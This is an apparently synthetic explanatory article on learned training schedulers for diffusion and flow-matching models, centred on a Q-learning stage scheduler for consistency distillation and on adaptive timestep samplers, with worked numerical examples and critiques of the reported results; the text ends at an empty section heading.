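# Automated curricula for training generative models: what learned schedulers optimise and how to audit them

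## What a training scheduler controls

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, text or sound resembling the data it learned from. Training repeats a small step many times. Each step measures the network's error on a batch of examples, called the loss, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it slightly. The examples pose different kinds of problems. For instance, an image model has to clean up lightly damaged pictures as well as produce pictures from near-total static, and a language model has to continue both computer code and legal prose. A training scheduler is the rule that decides how many steps each kind of problem gets. Most schedulers are probability distributions that engineers choose in advance, but a learned scheduler changes its choices during the run in response to measurements of the model.

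### Noise levels and the direction of time

Take a photograph of a dog, stored as an array of pixel values $x_0$, and an array of the same size filled with random Gaussian numbers, $x_1$. Flow matching, the training method behind image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, mixes the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At t = 0.1 the mixture is a slightly grainy photograph of a dog. At t = 0.9 it is static, with at most the rough placement of light and dark still visible. The network receives the mixture and t, and must output the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the photograph to the noise. The loss is the squared error of that output. For a single pixel with image value 0.8 and noise value −0.5, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.475 and the correct velocity is −1.3. Subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture recovers the image value of 0.8.

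To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the network's velocity backwards in steps to t = 0. It needs many steps because many photographs could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the network can at best output the average of the corresponding velocities. At t = 1 that average points to the mean of the whole dataset, so a single step from there to t = 0 produces a blurry image.

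Diffusion models, the older family, use different mixing coefficients and often predict the noise instead of the velocity. Changing the loss weights converts one prediction target into another, so how to divide training among noise levels is much the same question for both families.

From here on, t = 0 means clean data and t = 1 means pure noise. The literature has no single convention. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, also puts the data at t = 0, but *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) puts noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses $x_0$ for the clean image when it describes diffusion and for the noise when it describes rectified flow, a straight-line variant of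 flow matching. Generation settles the overall layout of a picture at high t and its fine texture at low t, so a reader who reverses the ends will mistake a finding about texture for one about layout. "Early" is also ambiguous, because it can mean early in generation (t near 1) or early in the training run.

### One network, many sub-problems

A single network handles every noise level and takes the level as an input. In *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy*, Hang, Gu and colleagues (2023) treated each level as a separate task. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on one narrow range of levels at a time (100 to 200, then 200 to 300, then 300 to 400, on a scale of 1,000) and measured the loss at all the others. The loss tended to fall at nearby levels and often rose at distant ones. *MUSE* (2026) still describes diffusion training as many tasks with conflicting gradients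 in its background material.

When all noise levels share the same weights, an update for nearly clean images also makes the model better or worse at handling static, and the scheduler controls this trade-off between levels. If each level had its own network, the scheduler would only need to decide when each network had trained enough.

Esser and colleagues reasoned that the middle noise levels are the hard ones. At t = 0 the input contains no trace of the noise, so the best prediction of the noise is its mean. At t = 1 the input contains no trace of the photograph, so the best prediction is the mean photograph. Both are easy to learn. *Curriculum Sampling* (Sun, 2026) measured the training loss across t and found a U shape instead, with the highest values near the data end. The two can both be right, because part of the loss at the ends is error that no training removes. At t = 0, for example,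 a network cannot predict the noise from the input, so its squared error stays large however long it trains. A high loss at one level therefore does not by itself show that more training there would help.

### Fixed samplers

The simplest scheduler draws the noise level t uniformly between 0 and 1. The Logit-Normal sampler, which Esser and colleagues brought into wide use, draws intermediate noise levels more often. It draws a number u from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then sets $t = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. With m = 0 and s = 1, about 73% of draws land between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% under uniform sampling. Only about one draw in 600 lands below 0.05, compared with one in 20 under uniform sampling. Making m negative shifts the draws towards clean data, and making it positive shifts them towards noise.

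Drawing a level more often amounts to giving its loss more weight. If $\ell(t)$ is the expected loss at level t and $\pi(t)$ the density of the sampler, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}[\ell(t)] = \int_0^1 \pi(t)\,\ell(t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathrm{uniform}}[\pi(t)\,\ell(t)].$$

Sampling a level twice as often has the same effect, on average, as doubling the weight on its loss. If a network were flexible enough to fit every level perfectly, these weights would affect how training reached the final solution but not the solution itself, as long as they were all positive. A real network has limited capacity and trains for a limited number of steps, so the weights determine which levels it fits accurately.

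Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants on two datasets and ranked them by a combination of image quality and agreement with the caption. The Logit-Normal sampler with m = 0 and s = 1 came first, with an average rank of 1.54, while uniform sampling averaged 5.67. Image quality was measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images on which lower is better. FID varied widely with the choice of m and s. On ImageNet with 25 generation steps, uniform sampling scored 49.70 and the top-ranked sampler 45.78, but a narrow Logit-Normal sampler tilted towards noise (m = 1, s = 0.6) scored 114.26. That narrow sampler still finished second in the combined ranking, helped by its high caption scores, so rankings of samplers can depend heavily on the metric used.

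Sun's results on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, suggest the opposite. Logit-Normal sampling was ahead between roughly 40,000 and 90,000 training steps, but uniform sampling overtook it and reached a best FID of 3.85, against 4.03 for the best fixed Logit-Normal. A hand-made schedule that switched from Logit-Normal to uniform sampling after 60,000 steps reached 3.22. The score was sensitive to the timing of the switch, rising to 3.34 at 50,000 steps and 3.45 at 70,000. These are the lowest scores along each run, on one small dataset, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are weak evidence. The change in which sampler leads is more interesting, because if the best allocation early in a run differs from the best allocation late in it, no fixed distribution is ideal. This is the main argument for letting the distribution change during training.

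### Cutting the path into stages

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, here in far fewer generation steps. If generation adds no fresh randomness, a trained teacher turns each starting noise sample into one image along a fixed path. *Consistency Models* (2023) trains the student to jump from any point on that path directly to the final image.

A training step goes as follows. Take an image and add noise up to some level $t_{n+1}$. Let the teacher take one small step along its path, down to the neighbouring level $t_n$. Ask the student for the endpoint from the first point, and ask a slowly updated copy of the student for the endpoint from the second. Both points lie on the same path, so the answers should agree, and the loss is their disagreement:

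$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_n\, d\big(f_\theta(x_{t_{n+1}}, t_{n+1}),\; f_{\theta^-}(\hat{x}_{t_n}, t_n)\big)\big].$$

Here f is the student, $\theta^-$ marks the slow copy, d is a distance and $w_n$ is a weight. Training adjusts only the first output. A student that gave the same output everywhere would make the distance zero, so the design also forces f to return its input unchanged at the clean end. Correct outputs then have to spread up the path from that end, one neighbour at a time.

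A jump across the whole path is hard to learn. *Phased Consistency Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the path into stages and trains the student to jump only to the lower edge of its current stage. With four equal stages, a point at t = 0.6 has its target at t = 0.5, and the trained student makes an image in four jumps. Each training step picks a stage uniformly at random, then picks a pair of neighbouring levels within it. The choice of stage is a simple control because it has only a handful of options and is made once per step. *Curvature-Adaptive Consistency Flow Matching* (CACFM; Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent to make that choice.

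### The same choice in language models

Language models usually have no noise level, but a scheduler can control other parts of their training. During pretraining, it can choose among data domains such as code, web pages and books. During reinforcement learning, it can choose among prompts, some of which the model already answers reliably and some of which it never gets right. In distillation, it can also choose what share of each training text the teacher writes.

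*Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) sets the teacher's share of the generated text with a single number, γ. Each word is drawn from a mixture with weight γ on the teacher's distribution and 1 − γ on the student's, so the student writes everything at γ = 0 and the teacher writes everything at γ = 1. For agents that act over many turns, *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) sets a probability that the teacher produces a given turn and lowers it to zero over the first 80% of training by default. *TCOD* (2026) linearly increases the number of steps in a task that the student carries out. The last two methods change the training mix on a fixed timetable, regardless of how fast the student learns.

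### Bandits and Q-learning

The curriculum is the changing distribution of training effort over sub-problems during a run. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) instead call the set of tasks the curriculum and the changing distribution a syllabus. The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve by trial and error.

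Suppose a scheduler has two options, a low-noise stage A and a high-noise stage B. Choosing one for the next update is an action. The state is the information the scheduler has when it chooses, such as which stage currently has the larger loss. After the update, the scheduler receives a number called the reward, which could be, for example, how much the loss on the chosen stage fell. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, often with some randomness so that the scheduler still tries options it has neglected.

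A bandit is the simplest learner of this kind. It ignores the state, keeps one running estimate of the reward for each option, and sees only the reward of the option it picked. If its estimate for B is 0.05 and the loss falls by 0.04 after it picks B, a learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation lowers the estimate to 0.049. Rewards change as the generator trains, so a stage that gave a large reward at step 1,000 may give little at step 50,000. Graves and colleagues used a bandit algorithm suited to changing rewards, and on some of their tasks it halved the time a network needed to reach a satisfactory level.

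Q-learning adds the state and a view of the future. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the reward now plus the rewards to come, with later ones discounted by a factor γ (unrelated to the mixing weight above). After each action it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Let the learning rate α be 0.1 and the discount factor γ be 0.9. Stage B has the larger loss, the scheduler picks B, and the entry for that pair is 0.20. The reward is again 0.04. Stage A then has the larger loss, and the best entry for this new state is 0.30. The bracketed term in the update is 0.04 + 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.11, so the entry rises to 0.211. The same reward lowered the bandit's estimate but raises this one, because most of the target comes from the table's own estimate of later rewards. Including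 that estimate is useful when one choice sets up the next, but it is a weakness when the later estimates are wrong.

### Three uses of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning enters this field in three places, and papers on all of them talk about policies and timesteps.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) treats the few-step student itself as the policy, to improve its outputs directly. The student's actions are the successive denoising steps, and its reward is the similarity between its finished image and the one the teacher makes from the same noise. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that this reward keeps rising after image quality has stopped improving, so they used FID on held-out data to decide how long to train.

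A learned scheduler can also choose the time steps used during generation. In *ART for Diffusion Sampling*, Huang, Tang and Zhou (2026) keep the trained model fixed and learn how fast to move along the sampling path, using a reward that penalises the estimated numerical error at each step. They learned a fixed list of times on CIFAR-10 and reused it on three other image datasets without retraining. Their longer paper, *Adaptive Reparametrized Time for Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (2026), reports that such lists also transfer to other solvers.

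A training scheduler serves the remaining use, choosing what to train next. Tian and colleagues describe the difference between output-improving methods and schedulers as one between "what to generate" and "how to learn". ReDiF's policy is the finished product, and ART's policy produces a list of times that anyone can inspect. By contrast, a training scheduler is no longer used once training ends, and its influence remains only in the generator's weights, mixed with everything else that shaped them.

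### Two objectives

The run therefore has two learners, each with its own objective. The scheduler's designers want a better generator, but Graves and colleagues note that measuring how one training sample affects the final goal usually takes too much computation or is impossible, so the scheduler maximises a proxy, such as the recent fall in a loss. Graves and colleagues also distinguish the goal of doing well on average over all tasks from that of doing well on one target task, with the others as stepping stones. Few-step image generation fits neither exactly, because an image passes through every stage but only the finished picture counts.

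If four stages receive shares $p_1$ to $p_4$ of the updates, the generator minimises $p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + p_3L_3 + p_4L_4$, where $L_i$ is the loss on stage $i$. A scheduler that changes the shares therefore changes the objective during training. The effect can be large. *Prediction–Loss Alignment for Sampler-Robust Flow Matching Training* (2026) describes a small synthetic test with three pairs of runs. The runs in each pair started from identical weights and used identical data and noise, but one used uniform sampling and the other used a Logit-Normal. Typical gradient sizes differed by about four orders of magnitude. Comparing the two runs' training losses could not show which network predicted better, because each loss was an average over a different mix of noise levels.

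## A Q-learning scheduler for consistency distillation

Phased consistency distillation picks a stage at random for each update. Tian and colleagues replaced the random pick with a small Q-learning agent and called the method CACFM. They tested it on two text-to-image models: FLUX, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an older diffusion model.

### Stages and jumps

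CACFM divides the path between image and noise into M = 4 stages. If the stages are equal, the boundaries between them lie at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Tian and colleagues name the stages initialization, structural formation, texture filling and final refinement, but in their analysis they place initialization at t = 0, which is the clean end under their definition of t. Because the names could mislead, this section refers to the stages by number, from stage 1, nearest the clean images, to stage 4, the noisiest.

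The student has to jump from any point in a stage to the stage's lower edge. In flow-matching notation, a student that outputs the velocity v at level t reaches the edge s by

$$x_s = x_t - (t-s)\,v.$$

A pixel with value 0.30 at t = 0.6 and a velocity of −1.3 lands on 0.43 at the edge t = 0.5. When t equals s, the formula returns its input unchanged, so the student meets the boundary condition automatically. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent formula for models that predict noise. They point out that the teacher predicts the direction at one point of the path, while the student has to predict a weighted average of the teacher's directions over the whole jump. If the teacher's velocity changes from −1.2 at t = 0.6 to −1.4 at t = 0.5, the student's correct output at t = 0.6 is about −1.3.

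Wang and colleagues also proved that if the consistency loss reached zero, the error of the student's jumps would be no larger than the order of the error in the teacher's numerical steps, both within a stage and across several consecutive stages. With a first-order solver, for instance, halving the spacing between neighbouring noise levels would halve the bound. This result makes the consistency loss a sensible thing to track, although it does not cover a loss that is small but positive, as it is in any real run.

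### One training iteration

Each iteration of CACFM runs in this order:

1. The scheduler ranks the four stages by their consistency losses. The ranking is the state.
2. It looks up that state in its Q-table and picks a stage, usually the one with the highest entry.
3. The program draws two neighbouring noise levels inside the stage and computes the consistency loss there, with the stage's lower edge as the target.
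4. It adds two further losses, updates the student's weights and moves the slow copy slightly towards the student.
5. The scheduler computes its reward from the consistency loss and updates one entry of the Q-table.

Suppose the latest losses for stages 1 to 4 are 0.310, 0.150, 0.207 and 0.212, which rank 1-4-3-2 from largest to smallest. Four stages can appear in 4! = 24 orders, so the table has a row for each of the 24 rankings and a column for each of the four stages. The scheduler stores only these 96 numbers and the running loss averages. To find the right row, a program can use a Lehmer code, a standard way of indexing permutations. It numbers the rankings from 0 to 23 and maps 1-4-3-2 to 5. Tian and colleagues list two other encodings, a vector with a single 1 among 24 positions and a grid of pairwise comparisons. All three carry the same information.

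The algorithm ranks "current losses", although each iteration trains only one stage. The other three losses must come either from earlier iterations or from extra passes through the student. Stored losses take less compute, but they go out of date when training another stage changes the shared weights. With stored losses, only the chosen stage's loss changes, so at most four states can follow each choice, one for each place that stage can take in the ranking.

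### The reward and the table update

The scheduler keeps a running baseline B for each stage, an exponential moving average of that stage's past consistency losses. If it picks stage m and the new loss is L, then

$$r = 100\,\big(B_m - L\big), \qquad B_m \leftarrow 0.95\,B_m + 0.05\,L.$$

Tian and colleagues chose a separate baseline for each stage because some stages naturally have higher losses than others. If a scheduler instead compared each loss with the one from the previous iteration, regardless of stage, switching from a stage with a loss of 0.31 to one with a loss of 0.15 would look like a large improvement even if the student had learned nothing.

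The rest of the update is ordinary Q-learning with learning rate 0.1 and discount factor 0.9. Continuing the example, the scheduler picks stage 4, whose baseline is 0.210, and the new loss is 0.204. The reward is 100 × (0.210 − 0.204) = 0.6. Stage 4's loss is now below stage 3's, so the ranking changes to 1-3-4-2. Let the old entry for stage 4 be 0.50 and the best entry in the new row be 0.70. Then

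$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.50 + 0.1\,\big[0.6 + 0.9\times 0.70 - 0.50\big] = 0.573,$$

and the new baseline is 0.95 × 0.210 + 0.05 × 0.204 = 0.2097.

A batch whose loss is above the baseline lowers the stage's entry. If the loss had been 0.216, the reward would have been −0.6 and the ranking would have stayed at 1-4-3-2. Assuming 0.50 was the best entry in that row, the entry for stage 4 would have fallen to 0.435 and the baseline would have risen to 0.2103.

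The published algorithm measures the loss of 0.204 before it updates the student's weights, so the reward reflects how earlier updates affected stage 4. The new update's effect on stage 4 will influence the reward only when the scheduler next picks that stage.

A decay of 0.95 puts about half of the baseline's weight on the losses from the last 14 times the scheduler picked the stage. If it picks the stage rarely, those losses may come from much earlier in the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten iterations from now counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward 50 iterations away for about half a percent. Rewards more than a few dozen iterations away therefore have little effect on the scheduler's choices, in a run of many thousands of iterations.

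The factor of 100 turns loss differences of a few thousandths into rewards that are easier to read. If the table starts at zero, the factor doesn't affect which stage the scheduler picks, because multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies every table entry by the same constant and doesn't change their order.

### Exploration

A scheduler that always picked the stage with the highest entry could get stuck on one that happened to give a high reward early. CACFM therefore picks a random stage with probability ε and the stage with the highest entry otherwise, a rule called ε-greedy. The value of ε falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 20,000 steps and then stays at 0.1.

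At step 0, CACFM samples stages uniformly. Halfway through the decay, at step 10,000, 55% of its choices are still random. Over all 20,000 steps, about 11,000 choices are random, or 2,750 per stage, so the learned preferences only gradually change a nearly uniform schedule.

After the decay, 10% of choices are still random, split equally among the four stages. On average, every stage therefore gets at least 2.5% of the updates, even if the table never favours it, and no stage gets more than 92.5%. A stage at the minimum is chosen about once in 40 iterations, so the 14 losses that dominate its baseline span about 560 iterations. Over that span, updates at other stages may have changed the student considerably.

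### The three losses that train the student

Tian and colleagues say that the consistency loss on its own tends to produce blurry images, or images with too little variety, when the student has only a few steps. They therefore train the student on a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMD}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

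The weights do not show how much each loss contributes to an update, since the three losses have different natural sizes.

DMD stands for distribution matching distillation. The consistency loss compares two jumps along one path, whereas DMD compares the student's images as a population with the teacher's. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) gives the standard form of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}} = \int w(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta,t}\,\|\,p_t\big)\,dt.$$

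Here $p_{\theta,t}$ is the distribution of the student's images after adding noise of level t, $p_t$ is the corresponding distribution for the teacher, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. We can't compute these distributions directly, but training requires only their scores. The score of a noisy image is the direction in which its probability rises fastest. To reduce the divergence, training moves each generated image along the teacher's score minus the student's score, towards images that the teacher makes more often than the student.

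The pseudocode in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) adds noise to a generated image, then has two networks remove it. One network models the teacher's images and the other models the student's. If a pixel has a value of 0.60 in the generated image, and the teacher's network restores it to 0.70 and the student's to 0.62, the gradient before scaling is 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08, so a descent step makes the pixel brighter. If both networks restored the pixel to 0.70, the gradient would be zero even though the pixel's actual value is 0.60, because DMD corrects an image only where the teacher's and student's distributions differ.

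To apply DMD to a flow-matching model, Tian and colleagues convert velocities into scores. For a noisy image x at level t, the score is

$$s(x,t) = -\frac{x+(1-t)\,v}{t}.$$

The derivation starts from the usual estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0 = x - tv$. Tweedie's formula, a standard result about Gaussian noise, gives the score as $-[x-(1-t)\hat{x}_0]/t^2$. Substituting the estimate into this formula yields the expression above. For example, a noisy pixel of 0.475 at t = 0.25 with a velocity of −1.3 has a score of 2.0, so a brighter pixel would be more probable.

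CACFM estimates a clean image with the student, mixes it with fresh noise at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and compares the two scores there. The scheduler has no say in this second noise level. It controls only the stage that the student's input comes from. (The published gradient formula has the teacher's score minus the student's, the direction in which the image should move. A program that minimises the loss by gradient descent needs the opposite sign.)

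Standard DMD trains a separate network to estimate the student's score, as *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* describes. This network starts from the teacher's weights and trains on the student's changing output throughout the run. CACFM avoids the need for it by using the student to estimate its own score. This is only an approximation, because the score formula requires the velocity at a single point, while a phased student learns the average velocity over a jump. The student is also never trained to remove noise from its own images, which is how the separate network learns to model them well. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a student that relies on its own score estimates could drift into poor solutions, and they count on the third loss to prevent this.

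That third loss comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the student's jumps from those of the slow copy, given the text prompt and with a little noise added to both. Wang and colleagues had added an adversarial loss to phased distillation for a similar reason: they considered ordinary distance measures too coarse to teach fine detail in a few steps. In the usual hinge version, the discriminator D tries to score the target images above 1 and the student's images below −1, by minimising

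$$\max\big(0,\,1-D(\text{target})\big)+\max\big(0,\,1+D(\text{student})\big),$$

while the student tries to raise its own score. The formula printed in the CACFM paper has the target image in both terms. Taken literally, it would give the student no gradient at all, so it is presumably a misprint.

All three losses train the student, but the scheduler's reward depends only on the consistency loss. Tian and colleagues excluded the other two because their values vary too much from batch to batch. The scheduler can therefore be rewarded even when the student's total loss rises. For example, if the consistency loss is 0.006 below its baseline and the adversarial loss is 0.3 higher than usual, the weighted total has risen by 0.024, but the scheduler still receives a reward of 0.6 and becomes more likely to pick that stage again.

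### Why a ranking and a table

A scheduler could instead feed the four losses into a neural network as continuous inputs, or choose the exact noise level rather than one of four stages. Tian and colleagues argue that this would turn the problem into a continuous control task too hard to learn during a single training run. A table with 24 rows needs far less experience, and they say it converges quickly.

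The number of rows grows factorially with the number of stages. With three stages the table has 6 rows and 18 entries, and with six stages it has 720 rows and 4,320 entries. According to Tian and colleagues, too few stages would group parts of the path that behave differently, and too many would give the scheduler little data on each ranking early in the run.

The same ranking can also recur throughout training. Stage 1 can have the largest loss at step 1,000 and again at step 100,000. Consistency losses shrink over a run, so if the table were indexed by their raw values, the scheduler would keep reaching rows it had never visited. However, a ranking doesn't record the size of the gaps between losses. Losses of 0.310, 0.212, 0.207 and 0.150 give the same state as losses of 0.211, 0.210, 0.209 and 0.208 if the stages are in the same order. In the second case, ordinary variation between batches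 could change the ranking at almost every step.

The paper uses Q-learning, rather than simply favouring stages with high losses, because a choice may increase rewards later. How accurately the Q-table estimates the value of such choices depends on how well a ranking of losses predicts future rewards.

Tian and colleagues report that a CACFM iteration takes about 1.18 times as long as an iteration of ordinary phased distillation, and they attribute the difference to the scheduler and the DMD loss together. Updating one entry of the scheduler's 96-entry table takes only a handful of arithmetic operations, so the DMD loss must account for nearly all of the additional time.

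### The reported scores

Tian and colleagues trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and tested on 15,000 random images from another such collection, CC3M. Their main measure is FID, the distance between two Gaussian distributions, one fitted to an image-recognition network's outputs for the generated images and the other to its outputs for the real images. FID depends on which real images are used and how many, so these scores are not comparable with other papers' scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

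On FLUX, they compared CACFM with four other fast generators. The closest competitor was Schnell, the few-step version released by the developers of FLUX.

| Method | FID, 4 steps | FID, 8 steps | FID, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 58.22 | 46.24 | 43.66 |
| TDD | 45.81 | 41.65 | 41.12 |
| Hyper-SD | 45.35 | 43.86 | 43.40 |
| Schnell | 41.19 | 40.47 | 39.89 |
| CACFM | 39.19 | 36.96 | 37.62 |

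CACFM has the lowest FID in every column. Tian and colleagues describe its advantage as most pronounced at four steps, but its lead over Schnell grows from 2.00 points at four steps to 3.51 at eight. They also claim that CACFM keeps improving with more steps than the four it was trained for. Its FID improves from four steps to eight, but is slightly worse at 16 than at eight.

CACFM's reported four-step FID on SDXL is 35.29, the lowest of nine methods, with the runner-up at 37.26. The paper presents these scores as a new state of the art and credits the scheduler with concentrating training on the difficult parts of the path. But the competing methods also differ from CACFM in their losses and training data, so the FID comparison measures whole systems, not the scheduler alone.

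Three further metrics predict how people would judge the images: HPSv2 and PickScore for preference, and the LAION Aesthetic Score for visual appeal. At four steps on FLUX, CACFM had the best aesthetic score, with 5.80 against 5.67 for Hyper-SD. It also had the best PickScore, but only by 21.316 to 21.313 for Schnell, which beat it on HPSv2 by 0.271 to 0.264. At four steps on SDXL, CACFM again had the best aesthetic score, with 5.89 against 5.88 for Hyper-SD, but came second on HPSv2 and third on PickScore.

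## Other methods for choosing which noise levels to train

CACFM rewards its scheduler when the loss at the chosen stage falls below that stage's recent average. Other methods measure the loss over the whole path, the slope of the loss between noise levels, or the model's confidence in its own predictions. Most adjust how often they train on each noise level, but some adjust the gap between the two levels in a training pair.

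### Counting the effect on every noise level

Kim, Ki and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Non-uniform Timestep Sampling for Accelerating Diffusion Model Training*, started from how much gradients vary between batches of images. They found that this variance can be a hundred times larger at some noise levels than at others. With the usual training loss, it was highest at low noise levels. If every level had its own network, the training steps each level needed would be roughly proportional to its variance, so it would make sense to sample levels in the same proportion.

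On CIFAR-10 this did much worse than uniform sampling, with an FID of 11.3 after a million steps compared with 3.19. This is probably because the noise levels share weights. Hang and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on a narrow range of levels made distant levels worse. When Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on levels 0 to 199 out of 1,000, the cleanest fifth, the loss at the other levels rose by much more than it fell at the trained ones.

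The sampler that Kim and colleagues built therefore earns its reward from the change at all T levels:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\big[L_\tau(\theta_k) - L_\tau(\theta_{k+1})\big].$$

Here $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k+1}$ are the generator's weights before and after the update. The losses are weighted as in the variational bound, which is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the training data. Suppose there are four noise levels, and an update lowers the loss by 0.08 at the level it trained but raises it by 0.03 at each of the other three. A reward based on the trained level alone would be 0.08. The reward above is (0.08 − 0.09)/4 = −0.0025, so the sampler becomes less likely to make that choice again.

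The sampler itself is a small network that reads the clean training image and outputs two positive numbers, a and b. These define a Beta distribution, from which the program draws the noise level on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$p(t) \propto t^{\,a-1}(1-t)^{\,b-1}.$$

With a = b = 1, sampling is uniform. With a = 2 and b = 5, the draws cluster near the clean end, with a mean of 0.29. With a = b = 0.5, two-thirds of the draws fall below 0.25 or above 0.75. Learning two numbers is much easier than learning 1,000 separate probabilities, and neighbouring levels automatically get similar probabilities. The sampler learned to favour low noise levels with a linear noise schedule, and both ends of the range with a cosine schedule.

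### The look-ahead problem

To choose the best level for the next update, the sampler would need to know $\Delta_k$ for each candidate. That would take 1,000 trial updates, each followed by a measurement of the loss at 1,000 levels. Kim and colleagues instead let the sampler draw a level, make that one update and measure what it did. They then adjust the sampler's weights φ by policy gradient, with a step size γ:

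$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \gamma\,\Delta_k\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi.$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the sampler's last choice more likely. The more the loss falls, the more strongly the update reinforces that choice, while a rise in the loss discourages it. An entropy bonus keeps the Beta distribution from narrowing too early. Because the sampler learns only from past updates, the method works only if the benefit of training a given level changes slowly.

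Even one exact value of $\Delta_k$ takes 2,000 forward passes through the generator, one before and one after the update at each level. An ordinary training iteration costs about as much as four. The approximation works as follows:

1. Once every 40 updates, the program measures the change in loss at all 1,000 levels, but for a single image. It keeps the last 20 of these measurements.
2. A regression on those 20 measurements picks the three levels whose changes best predict the total.
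3. The program measures the change at those three levels on a full batch, and the average of the three is the reward.

This takes about 21 forward passes per reward by the paper's estimate, or roughly half a pass per training iteration. The paper's estimate for the whole method is 1.41 times the compute of ordinary training, and the measured figure was about 1.5 times.

I have some doubts about the second step.

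With 1,000 candidate levels and only 20 measurements, some levels will correlate strongly with the total by chance. The regression score also ignores the direction of the correlation, so a level can score highly even if its loss tends to rise when the total falls. The plain average then counts that level's change with the wrong sign. Even so, three levels gave the best results for a given training time among the subset sizes Kim and colleagues tried.

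### What the learned sampler gained

The table shows FID on CIFAR-10 after different numbers of training steps. Min-SNR, from Hang and colleagues, is a fixed weighting that caps the weight of the cleanest noise levels.

| Method | Linear, 0.2M | Linear, 0.6M | Linear, 1.0M | Cosine, 0.2M | Cosine, 0.6M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.16 | 5.37 | 3.19 | 3.74 | 3.14 |
| Min-SNR | 4.40 | 3.28 | 3.16 | 3.51 | 3.07 |
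| Learned sampler | 3.99 | 3.10 | 2.94 | 3.87 | 3.00 |

On the cosine schedule, the learned sampler was worse than uniform sampling at 0.2M steps (3.87 versus 3.74, where lower is better) but overtook it later. Kim and colleagues attribute the slow start to the time the sampler needs to learn.

These comparisons are per step, and each step with the learned sampler takes about 1.5 times as long. On the linear schedule, the learned sampler still beats uniform sampling, because its 0.6M steps take about as long as 0.9M uniform steps and already reach 3.10. Its advantage over Min-SNR is less certain. On the cosine schedule, the learned sampler reached 3.06 after 0.4M steps, and Min-SNR reached 3.07 in about the same time, after 0.6M steps.

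On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues combined the two methods and lowered the FID at 1.0M steps from 4.54 with Min-SNR alone to 4.33. If the overhead there is similar, 1.0M steps with Min-SNR alone would take as long as about 0.67M steps with the combination. The combination scored 5.19 at 0.6M steps and 4.66 at 0.8M, so Min-SNR alone would probably have reached a lower FID in the same training time.

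The tables give one value per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. They are supposed to show the lowest score reached so far, which cannot rise, yet on a third schedule the score for uniform sampling rises from 4.04 at 0.2M steps to 4.32 at 0.4M.

### Cheaper signals

Later methods mostly use something easier to measure. *Stage-adaptive audio diffusion modeling* (2026) similarly defines the ideal allocation by the expected benefit of training each noise level at the current point in the run, but calls this impractical to estimate in large-scale training and uses the model's overall semantic progress instead. Designers can use a single number for the whole model to determine when the sampling distribution should change, but not which noise level needs more training, so they have to decide in advance how the distribution will change.

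*RayFlow* (2025) aims instead to estimate the training loss with low variance. It derives the best distribution over noise levels for each image-noise pair, and notes that a small batch has too few samples to estimate that distribution accurately.

*VADF* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a sampler that chooses noise levels for a robot-control diffusion model, which generates sequences of movements instead of images. The sampler's reward comes from the loss that each training step already computes, so it needs no extra passes through the generator. The sampler is meant to favour noise levels with high losses, but the reward in the paper's algorithm is minus the normalised loss, which would favour levels with low losses.

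The sign may hardly matter with the printed settings. The rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, and the entropy bonus has a coefficient of 10. The best sampling probability for a level with average reward r is then proportional to $e^{r/10}$. A level with an average reward of 2 would be only about 22% more likely to be sampled than one with an average of 0, so the sampler would stay close to uniform.

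### Sampling where the loss changes fastest

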